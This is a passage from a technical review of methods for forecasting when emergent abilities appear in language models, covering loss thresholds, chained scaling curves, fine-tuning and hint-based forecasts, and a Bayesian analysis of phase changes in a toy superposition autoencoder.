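The group proposes a new definition, by which an ability is emergent if models with higher pretraining loss lack it and models with lower pretraining loss have it. Unlike the 2022 definition, this allows a small model to gain an emergent ability through longer training. If $\eta$ is the threshold and chance performance counts as zero, the score at loss $L$ is

$$\text{score}(L) = \begin{cases} f(L) & \text{if } L < \eta \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

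where $f$ rises as the loss falls. To turn this into a forecast, one needs a scaling law for loss. The group uses one for model size, but the version for compute $C$ has the same form:

$$L(C) = L_\infty + \left(\frac{C_0}{C}\right)^{\alpha}, \qquad C_{\text{threshold}} = C_0\,(\eta - L_\infty)^{-1/\alpha}$$

Here $L_\infty$ is the loss that no amount of compute can remove, and $C_0$ and $\alpha$ come from fitting the curve to existing models.

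Suppose the fit gives $L_\infty = 1.6$, each tenfold increase in compute cuts the loss above $L_\infty$ by 20%, and a model trained with $10^{21}$ operations has a loss of 2.60. The curve then predicts a loss of 2.40 at $10^{22}$ operations and 2.24 at $10^{23}$, and it reaches the threshold of 2.2 at about $2 \cdot 10^{23}$. The forecast is sensitive to the threshold. If the ability starts at 2.1 instead, the model will need about $1.3 \cdot 10^{24}$ operations, more than six times as many.

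The scaling law gives every value in this calculation except $\eta$, which Du and colleagues found by observing models cross it. A developer whose best model has a loss of 2.4 will see the same flat performance curve whether an ability starts at a loss of 2.2, at 1.8 or never. Du and colleagues say that larger models may not bring any new turning points. The method is most useful for predicting when a second model will gain an ability that a first model, trained on the same data, already has.

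Another limitation is that scores on an English exam, a Chinese exam and two sets of math problems all start to improve at a loss of about 2.2, so the threshold doesn't show which improves first. The true values may differ by less than the experiment could detect. Snell and colleagues located the turning points in OpenLLaMA more precisely by fitting a flat line joined to a sloping one. Three checkpoints of the 3-billion-parameter model were past the turning point for GSM8K, with accuracies below 3%, but none had reached the turning point for MMLU, so GSM8K started to improve at a slightly higher loss in those models.

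Thresholds can lie further apart in simpler settings. *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025) studies small transformers that have to resume a sequence from earlier in their input. Models of every size began to predict the second resumed entry at a loss slightly above 0.10 and the first at about 0.065, except that in one setting the smallest model began to predict the first entry at a loss about 0.02 higher than the others did. In this case loss does give the order in which the abilities appear, but finding that order still required training a model past both thresholds.

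### When the corpus or the tokenizer changes

The loss value of 2.2 is specific to one tokenizer, because loss per token depends on how much text a token contains. Longer tokens are harder to predict. If tokens average four bytes, a loss of 2.2 per token is 0.55 per byte. A model that predicts text equally well with three-byte tokens would have a loss of 1.65 per token.

Dividing the loss by the number of bytes solves most of this problem. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, did so for more than 6,000 checkpoints and compared each model's loss on general text, $L_x$, with its loss on the correct answers of benchmarks, $L_y$. The points followed a power law,

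$$L_y \approx K\,(L_x - E_x)^{\kappa} + E_y$$

where $E_x$ and $E_y$ are the lowest losses reachable with that training data. A different tokenizer shifted this curve only a little. So did replacing the transformer with Mamba, a quite different architecture, and model size made almost no difference. But changing the training corpus moved the curve substantially, and even removing duplicate documents from a corpus moved it slightly.

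The power law fitted equally well on a science test where Mamba never beat chance, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to extrapolate through the flat part of an accuracy curve. But the earlier objection still applies, because a falling loss on correct answers doesn't show that a model can distinguish them from wrong ones.

Snell and colleagues tested more directly whether the training corpus changes the loss threshold. They compared two versions of OpenLLaMA that differ only in their training text, measuring the loss of both on the same held-out documents from C4, a public collection of web pages. On MMLU and CommonsenseQA, the second version rose above chance at a higher loss than the first, so the threshold did change with the corpus.

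The text used to measure loss can also reverse a comparison between models. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) compared models trained on C4 with models trained on RedPajama, a more mixed corpus. On HellaSwag, the two sets fell on the same curve when loss was measured on C4, but the C4 models seemed much better at equal loss when it was measured on computer code. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in a conversation, the RedPajama models came out ahead with one measure of loss and the C4 models with the other. Neither measure is obviously the right one, so anyone reporting a loss threshold has to name the text used to measure it.

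A flat curve may also just mean that the models' losses are too similar. Lourie and colleagues found no trend on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, among models with a narrow range of losses, but a trend appeared among another study's models, whose losses varied more.

Training on some corpora may not produce a given ability, at least at practical scales. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) describes models trained on C4 with up to $6 \cdot 10^{21}$ operations. The models beat chance by more than 10 percentage points on eight benchmarks but stayed at chance on code and math, which the paper attributes to the lack of suitable text in C4.

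Developers increasingly train models on material that resembles the tests. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) argue that this explains much of what looks like emergence. After they adjusted for it, most of the sudden improvements disappeared, including some that the choice of metric couldn't explain. Accuracy on MMLU then began to rise at a much smaller scale, so a late start on MMLU may partly reflect limited training on that kind of question.

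Even when loss is measured the same way, models with equal loss can differ in ability. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models under Continued Pretraining for Language Adaptation* (Elhady, Agirre and Artetxe, 2025) describes training Llama 2 further on Basque. Including some English text barely changed the loss on Basque, but Basque test scores rose sharply only when it was included. Changing the random seed can have a similar effect. In the 80-seed experiment by Zhao and colleagues, the pretraining losses formed a single smooth cluster, but the losses on MMLU-style questions did not.

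One possible remedy is to use more than one loss. *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization* (2026) predicts accuracy from a model's losses on several kinds of text, and reports low errors on 14 benchmarks. A second formula predicts those losses from the model's size and the proportions of its training data, so a developer can estimate scores for an untried mixture. Fitting the formula that links losses to accuracy takes few training runs, because each run supplies many checkpoints, but it still requires runs in which accuracy has begun to change.

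### Explanations for a threshold

Berti and colleagues point out that the link between loss and ability is so far only a correlation, and suspect that both have a common cause. Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) present the most developed theory of what that cause could be in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*. The theory explains the sharp transitions they found when they mixed invented biographies into web text.

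They treat a fully trained model as the best possible use of a limited capacity $M$. Suppose the loss on web text falls with capacity as $A M^{-\alpha} + C$. An extra unit of capacity spent on web text then lowers that loss by about $\alpha A M^{-\alpha-1}$, a gain that shrinks as the model grows. A unit spent on biographies brings a gain proportional to $r\,p$, where $r$ is the share of biographies in the training data and $p$ is how often each fact appears in them. This gain stays constant until the model has stored all the facts. A small model therefore does best to ignore the biographies, and they become worth learning only when the first gain has fallen below the second. For small $r$, this happens at a share of about

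$$r_{\text{threshold}} \propto \frac{1}{p\,M^{\alpha+1}}$$

If $\alpha$ is 0.3, doubling the capacity lowers the required share by a factor of about 2.5.

A model with 410 million parameters memorized almost none of the facts when biographies made up 30% of its training data, but 80% of them when biographies made up 40%. More training hardly helped below the threshold. With biographies at 20% of the data, a 70-million-parameter model still scored near zero after training on each one about 3,000 times. The group found the same pattern when models had to calculate the slope of a line, and its power law also held for real facts from Wikipedia.

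This would explain why loss thresholds exist and why they move with the corpus. For a fixed mixture, a model's capacity determines its loss on web text, so a capacity threshold is also a loss threshold, and changing the mixture shifts both. Unlike a loss threshold alone, the theory also predicts that knowledge of frequent facts appears before knowledge of rare ones. It is less clear how the theory applies to MMLU or GSM8K, since nobody knows how to count the "facts" behind a math problem. Because the theory describes fully trained models, it also doesn't explain why a large model in the middle of training and a small one near the end should pass the threshold at the same loss.

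*A Percolation Model of Emergence* (2024) offers a different explanation, based on the physics of networks, where adding random links suddenly joins most of the points into a single cluster. In its experiments, a transformer learns a formal language in which objects have properties. Once the model has seen enough object-property pairs, the links between objects and properties form one large cluster, and the model can infer pairs it has never seen. The theory predicts that the transition point grows roughly with the square root of the number of properties, so quadrupling the number of properties should double it. A forecaster could calculate this before training, but only for a language whose objects and properties are fully known.

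## Extrapolating benchmark scores from smaller or weaker models

A loss threshold, such as the 2.2 that Du and colleagues found in their experiments, indicates roughly when a score will start to rise, but not what score a particular future model will get. Developers usually forecast that score by chaining two fitted curves, one that predicts loss from training compute and one that predicts the task score from loss.

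### Two curves in a row

The loss that links the curves need not be the pretraining loss. *Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026) describes the usual procedure with a loss specific to the benchmark, and many forecasters take minus the log-probability of the correct answers. The second curve is S-shaped:

$$\text{score} \approx c + \frac{a}{1 + e^{\,b(L - \ell_0)}}$$

Here $c$ is the score from guessing, $c + a$ is the curve's upper limit, $\ell_0$ is the loss at which the score is halfway between those two, and $b$ sets the steepness. A forecaster trains several small models, fits both curves to their results, then uses the first curve to predict the large model's loss and the second to convert that loss into a score.

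Suppose a test has four options per question, so $c$ is 25% and $a$ is 75%. Three small models have losses of 1.60, 1.36 and 1.16, a 15% drop for each tenfold increase in compute. If that continues, a model with a thousand times the compute of the largest one will have a loss of 0.71. The table compares two choices for the second curve.

| Training compute (operations) | Loss | Score if $b=10$, $\ell_0=0.8$ | Score if $b=6$, $\ell_0=0.5$ |
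|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{19}$ | 1.60 | 25.0% | 25.1% |
| $10^{20}$ | 1.36 | 25.3% | 25.4% |
| $10^{21}$ | 1.16 | 27.1% | 26.4% |
| $10^{22}$ | 0.98 | 35.4% | 28.9% |
| $10^{24}$ | 0.71 | 78.3% | 41.6% |

On a test of 1,000 questions, the standard error of a score near 25% is about 1.4 percentage points. The two curves differ by less than that for all three small models, so we can't tell from these data whether to forecast 78% or 42%. An error in the predicted loss matters much less here. If the large model's loss is 2% higher than expected, the steeper curve gives 76% instead of 78%. Training one more model, with $10^{22}$ operations, would probably show which curve is better, because the curves are more than six points apart at that scale.

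Fits to real data go wrong in the same way. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (Van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) fitted an S-curve relating score directly to model size, using the scores of the two smallest Qwen2.5 models on AIME, a set of competition math problems. The curve predicted a score close to 100% for the 32-billion-parameter model, which actually scored 12%.

### GPT-4, Llama 3 and Delphi

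The best-known early forecast is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss on its own code from models with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. It also predicted results on HumanEval, a set of Python programming problems, from models with at most a thousandth of the compute. For HumanEval it skipped the loss and fitted a power law from compute $C$ to the average logarithm of the pass rate:

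$$-\,\text{mean}\big[\log(\text{pass rate})\big] = \alpha\, C^{-k}$$

The logarithm of zero is undefined, so OpenAI used only problems that every model in the fit had solved at least once in a large number of attempts. The method therefore required some sign of the ability on every problem. OpenAI set aside the 15 hardest problems, sorted the rest into six groups by how well smaller models did on them, and registered its predictions before training ended. The published graph covers the third-easiest group, where the forecast was very accurate. OpenAI says its predictions for the other groups were almost as accurate, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest one, but it gives no error figures.

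The same report describes a case where extrapolation would have failed. The Hindsight Neglect task involves judging whether a bet was wise regardless of how it turned out. Earlier models got worse at it as they grew, but GPT-4 reversed the decline.

Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a two-step forecast for ARC Challenge, a multiple-choice test of school science. Meta trained models with 40 million to 16 billion parameters, each using between $6 \cdot 10^{18}$ and $10^{22}$ operations. It extrapolated from these models' loss on the correct answers to predict the loss of its flagship model. The flagship took $3.8 \cdot 10^{25}$ operations to train, 3,800 times as many as the largest run in the fit. The final forecast slightly underestimated the flagship's score.

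But the second step extrapolated over a much shorter range. To fit the S-curve, Meta added its older Llama 2 models, the largest of which used about a fiftieth of the flagship's compute, so the data already covered much of the rise in accuracy. The flagship's score was also close to the maximum (96.9% after fine-tuning), and near the top of an S-curve, an error in the estimated steepness has little effect on the predicted score.

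A more recent example is Delphi, a series of models that Marin, an open research project, built to study scaling. According to Marin's *About Delphi*, the team preregistered a forecast of the largest model's loss, using 300 times less compute than the model itself, and the forecast was within 0.2% of the actual loss. Benchmark scores were harder to forecast because, below about $10^{21}$ operations, Delphi models score near chance even while the underlying probabilities improve smoothly. The team therefore fitted the second curve to other developers' models.

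Using a loss-to-score curve from outside models is reasonable if loss and score are related in the same way for those models and the model being forecast. The comparisons by Mayilvahanan and colleagues give some reason to doubt this, since changing the training corpus shifted the relation between general loss and benchmark loss. The method also can't forecast an ability that no existing model has, because no model can supply the curve.

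### Predicting one benchmark from others

Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, extended this kind of borrowing to about a hundred public models. They replaced loss with a few numbers that summarize a model's results on standard benchmarks. For a model $m$ in a family $f$, such as the Llama 2 models, the method assumes

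$$S_m \approx \theta_f \log C_m + \nu_f, \qquad \log\frac{\text{score}_m}{1-\text{score}_m} \approx \beta \cdot S_m + \alpha$$

where $S_m$ is the list of summary numbers and $C_m$ is training compute. The first relation differs between families, because some developers get more ability out of the same compute. The second is the same for everyone, and it is an S-curve written in another form.

The researchers analyzed 77 models from 21 families on eight benchmarks. Three weighted combinations of the scores accounted for about 97% of the variation between models. The first, a rough measure of general ability, accounted for nearly 80% on its own. Within each family, this measure rose almost linearly with the logarithm of compute.

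They then fitted the second relation to 47 models trained with no more compute than the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 ($8.4 \cdot 10^{22}$ operations) and predicted the scores of 30 models above that limit. The tasks included two that Wei and colleagues had listed as emergent, unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian. For two arithmetic tasks, they had to lower the limit to a quarter of its original value because too many models below it already had nearly perfect scores. The predictions were much more accurate than extrapolations from compute, and Ruan and colleagues could often predict where scores would rise steeply using only models that scored slightly better than chance.

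They also preregistered their curves in May 2024 and checked them that September against 20 newer models. The forecasts held up well, including for the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, which used about 450 times the compute of the original limit. In another test, they predicted GPT-4's scores on two benchmarks for agents (programs that act over many steps) from models that scored at least ten points lower.

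These results are impressive, but the forecasters knew more than the compute ratio suggests. They predicted GPT-4's score as an agent from its own scores on exams, math and programming, so they were forecasting how an existing model would do on a further test. To forecast a model that nobody has trained, one also has to extrapolate the first relation within its family, which a change in training data or method can alter.

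### Probability that moves among the wrong answers

Scores on multiple-choice benchmarks are hard to predict, even though the model only has to rank a few options. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) explain why in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* They tested five model families on twelve benchmarks and traced the steps that turn the model's probabilities on each question into a score.

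A model assigns the correct answer a probability among all possible continuations of the text. The tester divides this by the total probability of the listed options to get the correct option's share. Accuracy depends only on whether that share is the largest. Unlike the original probability, the share and accuracy also depend on the probabilities of the wrong options.

Suppose a model gives the right option 0.4 of the probability it assigns to a question's four options. It answers correctly if the other three have 0.2 each, but incorrectly if one of them has 0.6. Du and colleagues objected to measuring only the loss on the correct answer because it also ignores the wrong options. For example, suppose a larger model raises the right option's probability among all continuations from 0.10 to 0.20, while the strongest wrong option's probability rises from 0.05 to 0.30. The loss on the correct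 answer falls from 2.30 to 1.61, but the model's answer changes from right to wrong.

To measure this effect, the group correlated each question's score with compute within a model family. On ARC Challenge, when the score was the log-probability of the right answer, the correlation exceeded 0.75 for about 90% of questions. When the group divided the right answer's probability by the total for the listed options, only about 40% of questions passed that level. Converting the resulting shares into a Brier score made little further difference, and converting them into accuracy lowered the correlations again. So the Brier score doesn't recover the correlation lost by comparing the right answer with the wrong ones, even though it removed the jumps in the earlier re-scoring.

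Schaeffer and colleagues argue that such shifts don't cancel out over a whole test, because whether a shift changes the answer depends on how close each wrong option is to the right one. Yet Meta forecast average accuracy on this benchmark quite well. The two findings are compatible if the wrong options have a similar average effect in the models used for the fit and in the target model. An S-curve fitted to models well above chance would then include that effect, although it couldn't predict which questions the target model will get right.

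The group suggests forecasting the probability of each wrong option separately. Probabilities on right and wrong options tend to rise together as compute grows, perhaps because a model learns what kind of answer the question calls for. But the probability on wrong options varies by several orders of magnitude for the same probability on the right one. The group leaves open whether anyone can extrapolate it.

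### How many tasks scale regularly

Lourie and colleagues re-examined the 46 tasks from an earlier study by Gadre and colleagues, looking for a simple relation between score $y$ and validation loss $x$, $y = a\,e^{cx} + b$. Only 18 tasks, or 39%, improved smoothly and predictably. On the other 28, scores either fell as models improved, changed direction, were very noisy, showed no trend, or stayed flat and then turned upward.

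Some tasks outside the 39%, those with a sudden rise in scores, may become predictable once the rise has begun. The group classed such a rise as irregular even if an S-curve describes it, because the curve is hard to extrapolate from its flat part. That criterion is fair for forecasting from small models. Scores that fall before they rise are a bigger problem.

The same task can also scale regularly in one study and irregularly in another. Lourie and colleagues compared ten tasks that two studies had in common and found different trends for three of them. Accuracy on CommonsenseQA went up and down in one study but rose cleanly in the other, which used more answer choices. The review *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) points out that forecasting task scores has the same difficulties as forecasting loss, plus new ones at each later stage of training and testing.

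Average scores across many benchmarks are easier to extrapolate than scores on single tasks. Schaeffer and colleagues report that Gadre and colleagues found clearer trends when they combined dozens of benchmarks. An average helps someone choose between two training recipes, but a dangerous ability that appears on one task would hardly change it.

Forecasts from the past two years show how much depends on the distance to the target:

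- *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) tests forecasts for a 12-billion-parameter Pythia model, on problems where the model has to produce an answer. They were useful when the largest model in the fit had at least about a hundredth of the target's compute. With only smaller models, the errors grew and the fitted parameters became unreliable.
- *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* goes straight from compute to accuracy, without the loss in between, and forecasts models with up to 6.7 times the training budget.
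- *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) replaces the S-curve with a small neural network that reads a model's past accuracies and its losses on individual tokens. Its average error on 66 tasks was 1.99 percentage points, against 3.56 for S-curves. An average like this can still hide a large miss on the few tasks that jump.

*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) estimates how high a score developers can reach with a given amount of pretraining compute and the training methods of the day. It fits an S-curve to the best results from earlier generations of models and compares the curve with results from later ones. The highest score attainable with a given amount of compute stayed mostly stable, except in mathematics, where it kept rising. A forecast of mathematical ability from older models would therefore have been too low, even with the right amount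 of compute.

### Fine-tuning weaker models to bring the ability forward

If all available models score at chance, one can try to make the ability appear early. Snell and colleagues did this by fine-tuning models, or training them a little further on examples of one task. They found that fine-tuned models begin to beat chance at a higher pretraining loss than models that only see a few examples in the prompt. Using more fine-tuning examples moves this point further toward weaker models.

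The forecast runs the shift backward. The group took checkpoints of the 3-billion-parameter OpenLLaMA model and fine-tuned each of them on subsets of different sizes. The loss $E$ at the turning point followed

$$E(D) = k\,(\log D)^{\alpha} + C$$

where $D$ is the number of fine-tuning examples and $k$, $\alpha$ and $C$ come from the fit. They then reduced $D$ to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt and read off the turning point for a model without fine-tuning. The most informative subsets were the smallest ones that still produced any improvement, often a few hundred examples.

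The researchers tested their forecasts on the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models. On all four benchmarks, the forecast of the loss at the turning point was within 0.1 of the true value. They then removed the later checkpoints from the fit to find out how early they could have made the forecast. They could predict the turning point up to 4.3 times ahead in compute on MMLU and 3.9 times on GSM8K, but only 2.3 times on CoLA (a test of whether sentences are grammatical) and 1.9 times on CommonsenseQA. On GSM8K, one forecast just missed the 0.1 limit even though an earlier one, from weaker checkpoints, had succeeded.

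A loss tolerance of 0.1 can cover a large difference in model size. In Snell and colleagues' forecast for APPS, a harder task, a loss difference of 0.15 corresponds to going from 70 billion parameters to 325 billion. APPS is a collection of difficult programming problems, of which the largest Llama 2 model solved 0.16%. They predicted that a model in the same series would begin to improve at about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion.

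Nobody has tested this forecast. Meta's next flagship model had 405 billion parameters, which is within the range, but Meta trained it on a new mixture of text and more than eight times as many tokens, so its results can't confirm the forecast.

Snell and colleagues acknowledge that a lead of four times is small next to the factor of 1,000 in OpenAI's forecast, but OpenAI started from problems that its small models could sometimes solve. The bigger uncertainty is why fine-tuning works. The researchers don't know whether it brings out an ability that the model already has in some form or speeds up a change that further pretraining would have caused anyway. They also warn that the method may fail for abilities that combine many skills, such as acting as an agent.

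### Giving small models part of the solution

Van Adrichem and colleagues leave the model unchanged and make the test easier. They show the model the beginning of a worked solution, or the whole solution with some words hidden. In a third version, a stronger model that has seen the solution helps choose each token. $H$ measures how much help the model gets, and $H = 0$ is the original test.

On GSM8K, the Delphi models stay near zero without help until about $10^{22}$ operations. With half the words of the solution visible, every model from $9 \cdot 10^{18}$ operations upward scores above 7%. More help and more compute have similar effects, so a single curve can cover both. Apart from a lower and an upper limit, it is

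$$\text{score} \approx \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}, \qquad z = \beta_1 \log_{10} C + \beta_2 H + \beta_3$$

One unit of help then has the same effect as $\beta_2/\beta_1$ tenfold increases in compute. Scores with help show how steep the curve is, which the near-chance scores in the worked example couldn't. Setting $H$ to zero gives the forecast for the original test.

The version with the stronger helper used models with at most $10^{20}$ operations to predict the score of the largest Delphi model, which had a thousand times as much compute. Its prediction was within 3 points of the true score of 25.9%. An ordinary S-curve fitted to the same models was 13 points too low, and still 12 points too low with models up to $10^{22}$ operations included. Across several model families and three benchmarks, help reduced the median error from 21 points to 4.3.

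The results depend on the details of the method, though. On Delphi, forecasts that extrapolated more than tenfold were much too low when the researchers hid words and much too high when they showed the beginning of the solution, so they averaged the two. With the stronger helper, they also needed several training runs at most compute levels. Using one run per level raised the mean error over nine forecasts from 3.3 points to 10.2. This fits the earlier evidence that random seeds affect when an ability appears.

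Fine-tuning and hints both let forecasters use models that fail the original test, but they require examples or worked solutions, so the forecaster must already know which ability to look for. There is also little evidence about false alarms from forecasts that use hints. Van Adrichem and colleagues excluded from their main comparison every pairing of model family and benchmark in which all the models scored zero, and those are the cases in which a forecast could predict an ability that never appears.

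## A toy autoencoder whose change of solution was calculated

Forecasting an ability from benchmark scores requires models that show some sign of it, at least with help. The free energy formula instead compares competing solutions by their loss and learning coefficient. Chen and colleagues used it to calculate a change of solution in a network with 18 parameters, then checked the result by sampling.

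### Six features in two dimensions

The network is a version of Anthropic's toy model of superposition. Superposition means storing more features than there are dimensions, by giving the features directions that overlap a little. Each input is a list of six numbers, one per feature. Five of them are zero and the sixth, chosen at random, lies between 0 and 1. The network compresses this list to a point in the plane and tries to reconstruct it:

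$$\hat{x} = \text{ReLU}(W^{\top}W x + b)$$

Each of the six columns of the matrix $W$ is an arrow in the plane that represents one feature. The six numbers in $b$ are biases, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. The loss is the squared reconstruction error.

If two arrows point in similar directions, an input on one feature also produces some output on the other. A negative bias suppresses this leakage, but it also suppresses small genuine values.

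In the best solutions, the arrows form regular polygons. The 5-gon has five arrows of length 1.17, spaced 72° apart, with biases of −0.28. It always outputs zero for the sixth feature, which accounts for about 0.056 of its loss of 0.06874. The 6-gon represents all six features with arrows of length 1.32, spaced 60° apart. Because its arrows are closer together, its biases have to be more negative, at −0.62, and it outputs zero for any feature value below about 0.35, compared with about 0.21 for the 5-gon. The 6-gon's loss is still lower, at 0.04819.

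Chen and colleagues cataloged 18 families of such solutions, many of them variants of the square. A plus sign marks a variant that outputs 1/12 for an ignored feature instead of zero. Since 1/12 is the feature's average value, this lowers the loss slightly, to 0.06180 for the 5⁺-gon.

For the 5-gon, the 5⁺-gon and the 6-gon, the learning coefficient is half the number of independent directions in which the loss rises. The 6-gon has 18 parameters, and the loss rises in every direction except rotation of the whole figure, so its coefficient is 17/2, or 8.5. In the 5-gon, the two coordinates of the sixth arrow and its bias can also change without affecting the loss, as long as the arrow stays short and the bias negative. That leaves 14 directions and a coefficient of 7. In the 5⁺-gon, the sixth arrow must be zero and its bias exactly 1/12, so the coefficient is 8.5 again.

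### When the free energies cross

Two solutions $a$ and $b$ are equally preferred when their free energies are equal:

$$nL_a + \lambda_a \log n + c_a = nL_b + \lambda_b \log n + c_b$$

Subtracting the left side from the right gives the crossing condition

$$n\,\Delta L + \Delta\lambda \log n + \Delta c = 0$$

where each $\Delta$ is the value for $b$ minus the value for $a$. If $b$ has the lower loss, $\Delta L$ is negative, and its term outweighs the others once $n$ is large enough. The $n$ that solves the equation is the critical sample size.

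From the 5-gon to the 6-gon, $\Delta L$ is 0.04819 − 0.06874 = −0.02055 and $\Delta\lambda$ is 1.5. The change in the constant, $\Delta c$, is harder to find. Chen and colleagues assume that most of it comes from the prior, the probability assigned to each parameter setting before any data. They use a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 for every parameter, which penalizes a solution by half the sum of its squared parameters. The penalty is 3.624 for the 5-gon and 6.378 for the 6-gon, which has larger arrows and biases, so $\Delta c$ is 2.7535.

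At $n = 601$, the 6-gon's advantage in fit is 0.02055 × 601 = 12.35. The penalty for its extra complexity is 1.5 × log 601 = 9.60, and the prior adds $\Delta c = 2.75$. These also total 12.35, so the formula predicts the switch at 601 examples. Without $\Delta c$, the switch would come at about 445. If the prior's standard deviation were 2 instead of 1, $\Delta c$ would be a quarter as large and the switch would come at about 485.

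### Checking the date by sampling

To test the prediction, the group sampled parameter settings from the posterior with a random walk that visits each region in proportion to its posterior weight. For each value of $n$, they generated ten datasets and kept 3,000 samples per dataset. They classified each sample by its number of positive biases and the number of corners of the shape enclosing its arrows. The most common solution changed from the 5-gon to the 6-gon between 600 and 700 examples.

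This is a good result, since nobody had adjusted the formula to fit the samples. But it is not a precise test of the constant, because any $\Delta c$ between about 2.7 and 4.6 would put the switch in that range. Contributions that the group neglected could therefore be fairly large, and the prediction would still agree with the samples.

The formula also passed two easier tests. With four features instead of six, the square reconstructs every input perfectly, so it should be preferred at every $n$, and the samples matched this prediction. With five features, the formula predicts a switch from the square to the 5-gon, which also appeared in the samples.

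Sampling worked only within a limited range of $n$. Below about 400 examples, the posterior spread out, and many samples didn't clearly belong to any polygon. At 4,000 examples, most of the random walks started near the 5⁺-gon and rarely left it, even though the 6-gon fits better.

The calculation also benefits from exact learning coefficients. Chen and colleagues' sampling estimates were 7.7 for the 5-gon and 9.0 for the 6-gon, which would put the switch at about 540, still close. But the estimates varied between sampling runs, with standard deviations of 0.85 and 0.59, so a forecaster who relied on one run for each solution would typically put the switch anywhere from about 210 to 920. Averaging many runs narrows this range, but it doesn't remove a bias like the one for the 5⁺-gon, where the average estimate was 9.9 and the true value is 8.5.

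The switch from the 4⁺-gon to the 5-gon is less certain. The difference in loss, $\Delta L$, is −0.03543, $\Delta c$ is 1.6207, and the group takes $\Delta\lambda$ to be 2. This gives a critical sample size of about 380, or 327 without the constant. The constant matters less than it did for the 6-gon because the difference in loss is larger, so each additional example has more effect. But no one has derived the 4⁺-gon's exact coefficient, since the loss isn't smooth enough there for the usual method. The group's own estimate of 5.76 would make $\Delta\lambda$ only 1.24 and move the switch to about 240 examples. Both estimates of the critical size also fall in the range where the sampling is hard to interpret.

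### The order of several switches

Without the constants, the crossing condition becomes

$$\frac{n}{\log n} = \frac{\Delta\lambda}{|\Delta L|}$$

The left side grows with $n$ once $n$ is at least 3, so the right side must be larger at a later switch. The loss reduction per unit of added complexity must therefore fall from each switch to the next.

| Switch | Loss reduction | Added complexity | Reduction per unit | Critical $n$ without constant | Critical $n$ with constant |
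|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4⁺-gon to 5-gon | 0.03543 | 2 | 0.018 | 327 | 380 |
| 5-gon to 6-gon | 0.02055 | 1.5 | 0.014 | 445 | 601 |
| 5-gon to 5⁺-gon | 0.00694 | 1.5 | 0.005 | about 1,590 | about 1,590 |

The 6-gon has been the preferred solution since well before 1,590 examples, so the last row only shows two lower-ranked solutions switching order.

The rule also identifies solutions that Bayesian preference will skip. In the network with five features, moving from the square to the 4⁺-gon lowers the loss by 0.010 and adds one unit of complexity. Moving from there to the 5-gon lowers the loss by another 0.041 and adds at most two units. The second step reduces the loss more per unit of complexity, so by the time there are enough examples to favor the 4⁺-gon over the square, the 5-gon is already better than both. As predicted, the 4⁺-gon never became the most common solution in the samples,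 although its loss is lower than the square's.

The order may be more useful for forecasting than the dates, because it depends only on ratios of loss to complexity. Predicting it still requires a list of the candidate solutions, and large differences in the constants can change the order.

### What gradient training did

Everything so far concerns Bayesian preference, but developers train networks by gradient descent. Chen and colleagues trained the six-feature network on 1,000 examples. They started 30 runs near a square and 400 from posterior samples taken at $n = 100$. The loss fell in steps, with long plateaus at the losses of the known polygons. The estimated learning coefficient rose at each drop, a pattern the group calls opposing staircases.

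None of these runs went from the 5-gon to the 6-gon, although the 6-gon has most of the posterior weight at 1,000 examples. The group suggests that the change may be possible but very unlikely at any given training step.

Part of the reason may be that the 5-gon's loss does not depend, within limits, on the sixth arrow or the sixth bias, so there is no slope for training to follow towards the missing feature. The same flatness gives the 5-gon its low learning coefficient. A property that favors a solution in Bayesian theory may therefore also make it hard for gradient descent to leave. This can't be the whole explanation, because some runs did go from the 5-gon to the 5⁺-gon, which requires a change in the sixth bias.

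### The Bayesian antecedent hypothesis

Chen and colleagues propose a hypothesis that allows for the missing change. Under their Bayesian antecedent hypothesis, whenever training moves a network from one solution to another, Bayesian preference also switches between the same two solutions at some critical sample size. The reverse need not hold, so a Bayesian switch that never occurs in training does not contradict the hypothesis.

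Training lowers the loss, so if the constants are left out, the crossing condition has a solution only if the learning coefficient rises. The estimated coefficient rose in all eight kinds of change that the group observed. When the group included the constants and plotted the free energies, the curves crossed in six of the eight cases. In the other two, the curves would cross at such small $n$ that the group calls the analysis inconclusive.

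But the hypothesis could hardly have failed this test. With the 18 known solutions sorted from highest to lowest loss, the estimated coefficient rises at 15 of the 17 steps. Almost any process that moved from one of these solutions to another with lower loss would have shown the loss falling in steps while the coefficient rose in steps, whether or not the process was related to Bayesian learning.

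The ordering rule is a somewhat stricter test. If the changes in training come in the same order as their Bayesian counterparts, the loss reduction per unit of complexity should fall from one change to the next. The observed sequences fit this, although the first two ratios in the longest one are nearly equal.

Even if the hypothesis is true, it can't be used to predict when a change will happen in training. Some runs went from the 5-gon to the 5⁺-gon with a fixed set of 1,000 examples, although the formula gives a critical sample size of about 1,590 for that change. At 1,000 examples, the 5-gon still ranks above the 5⁺-gon in Bayesian preference. So a developer can't treat the critical sample size as the minimum amount of data needed for the change to occur in training.

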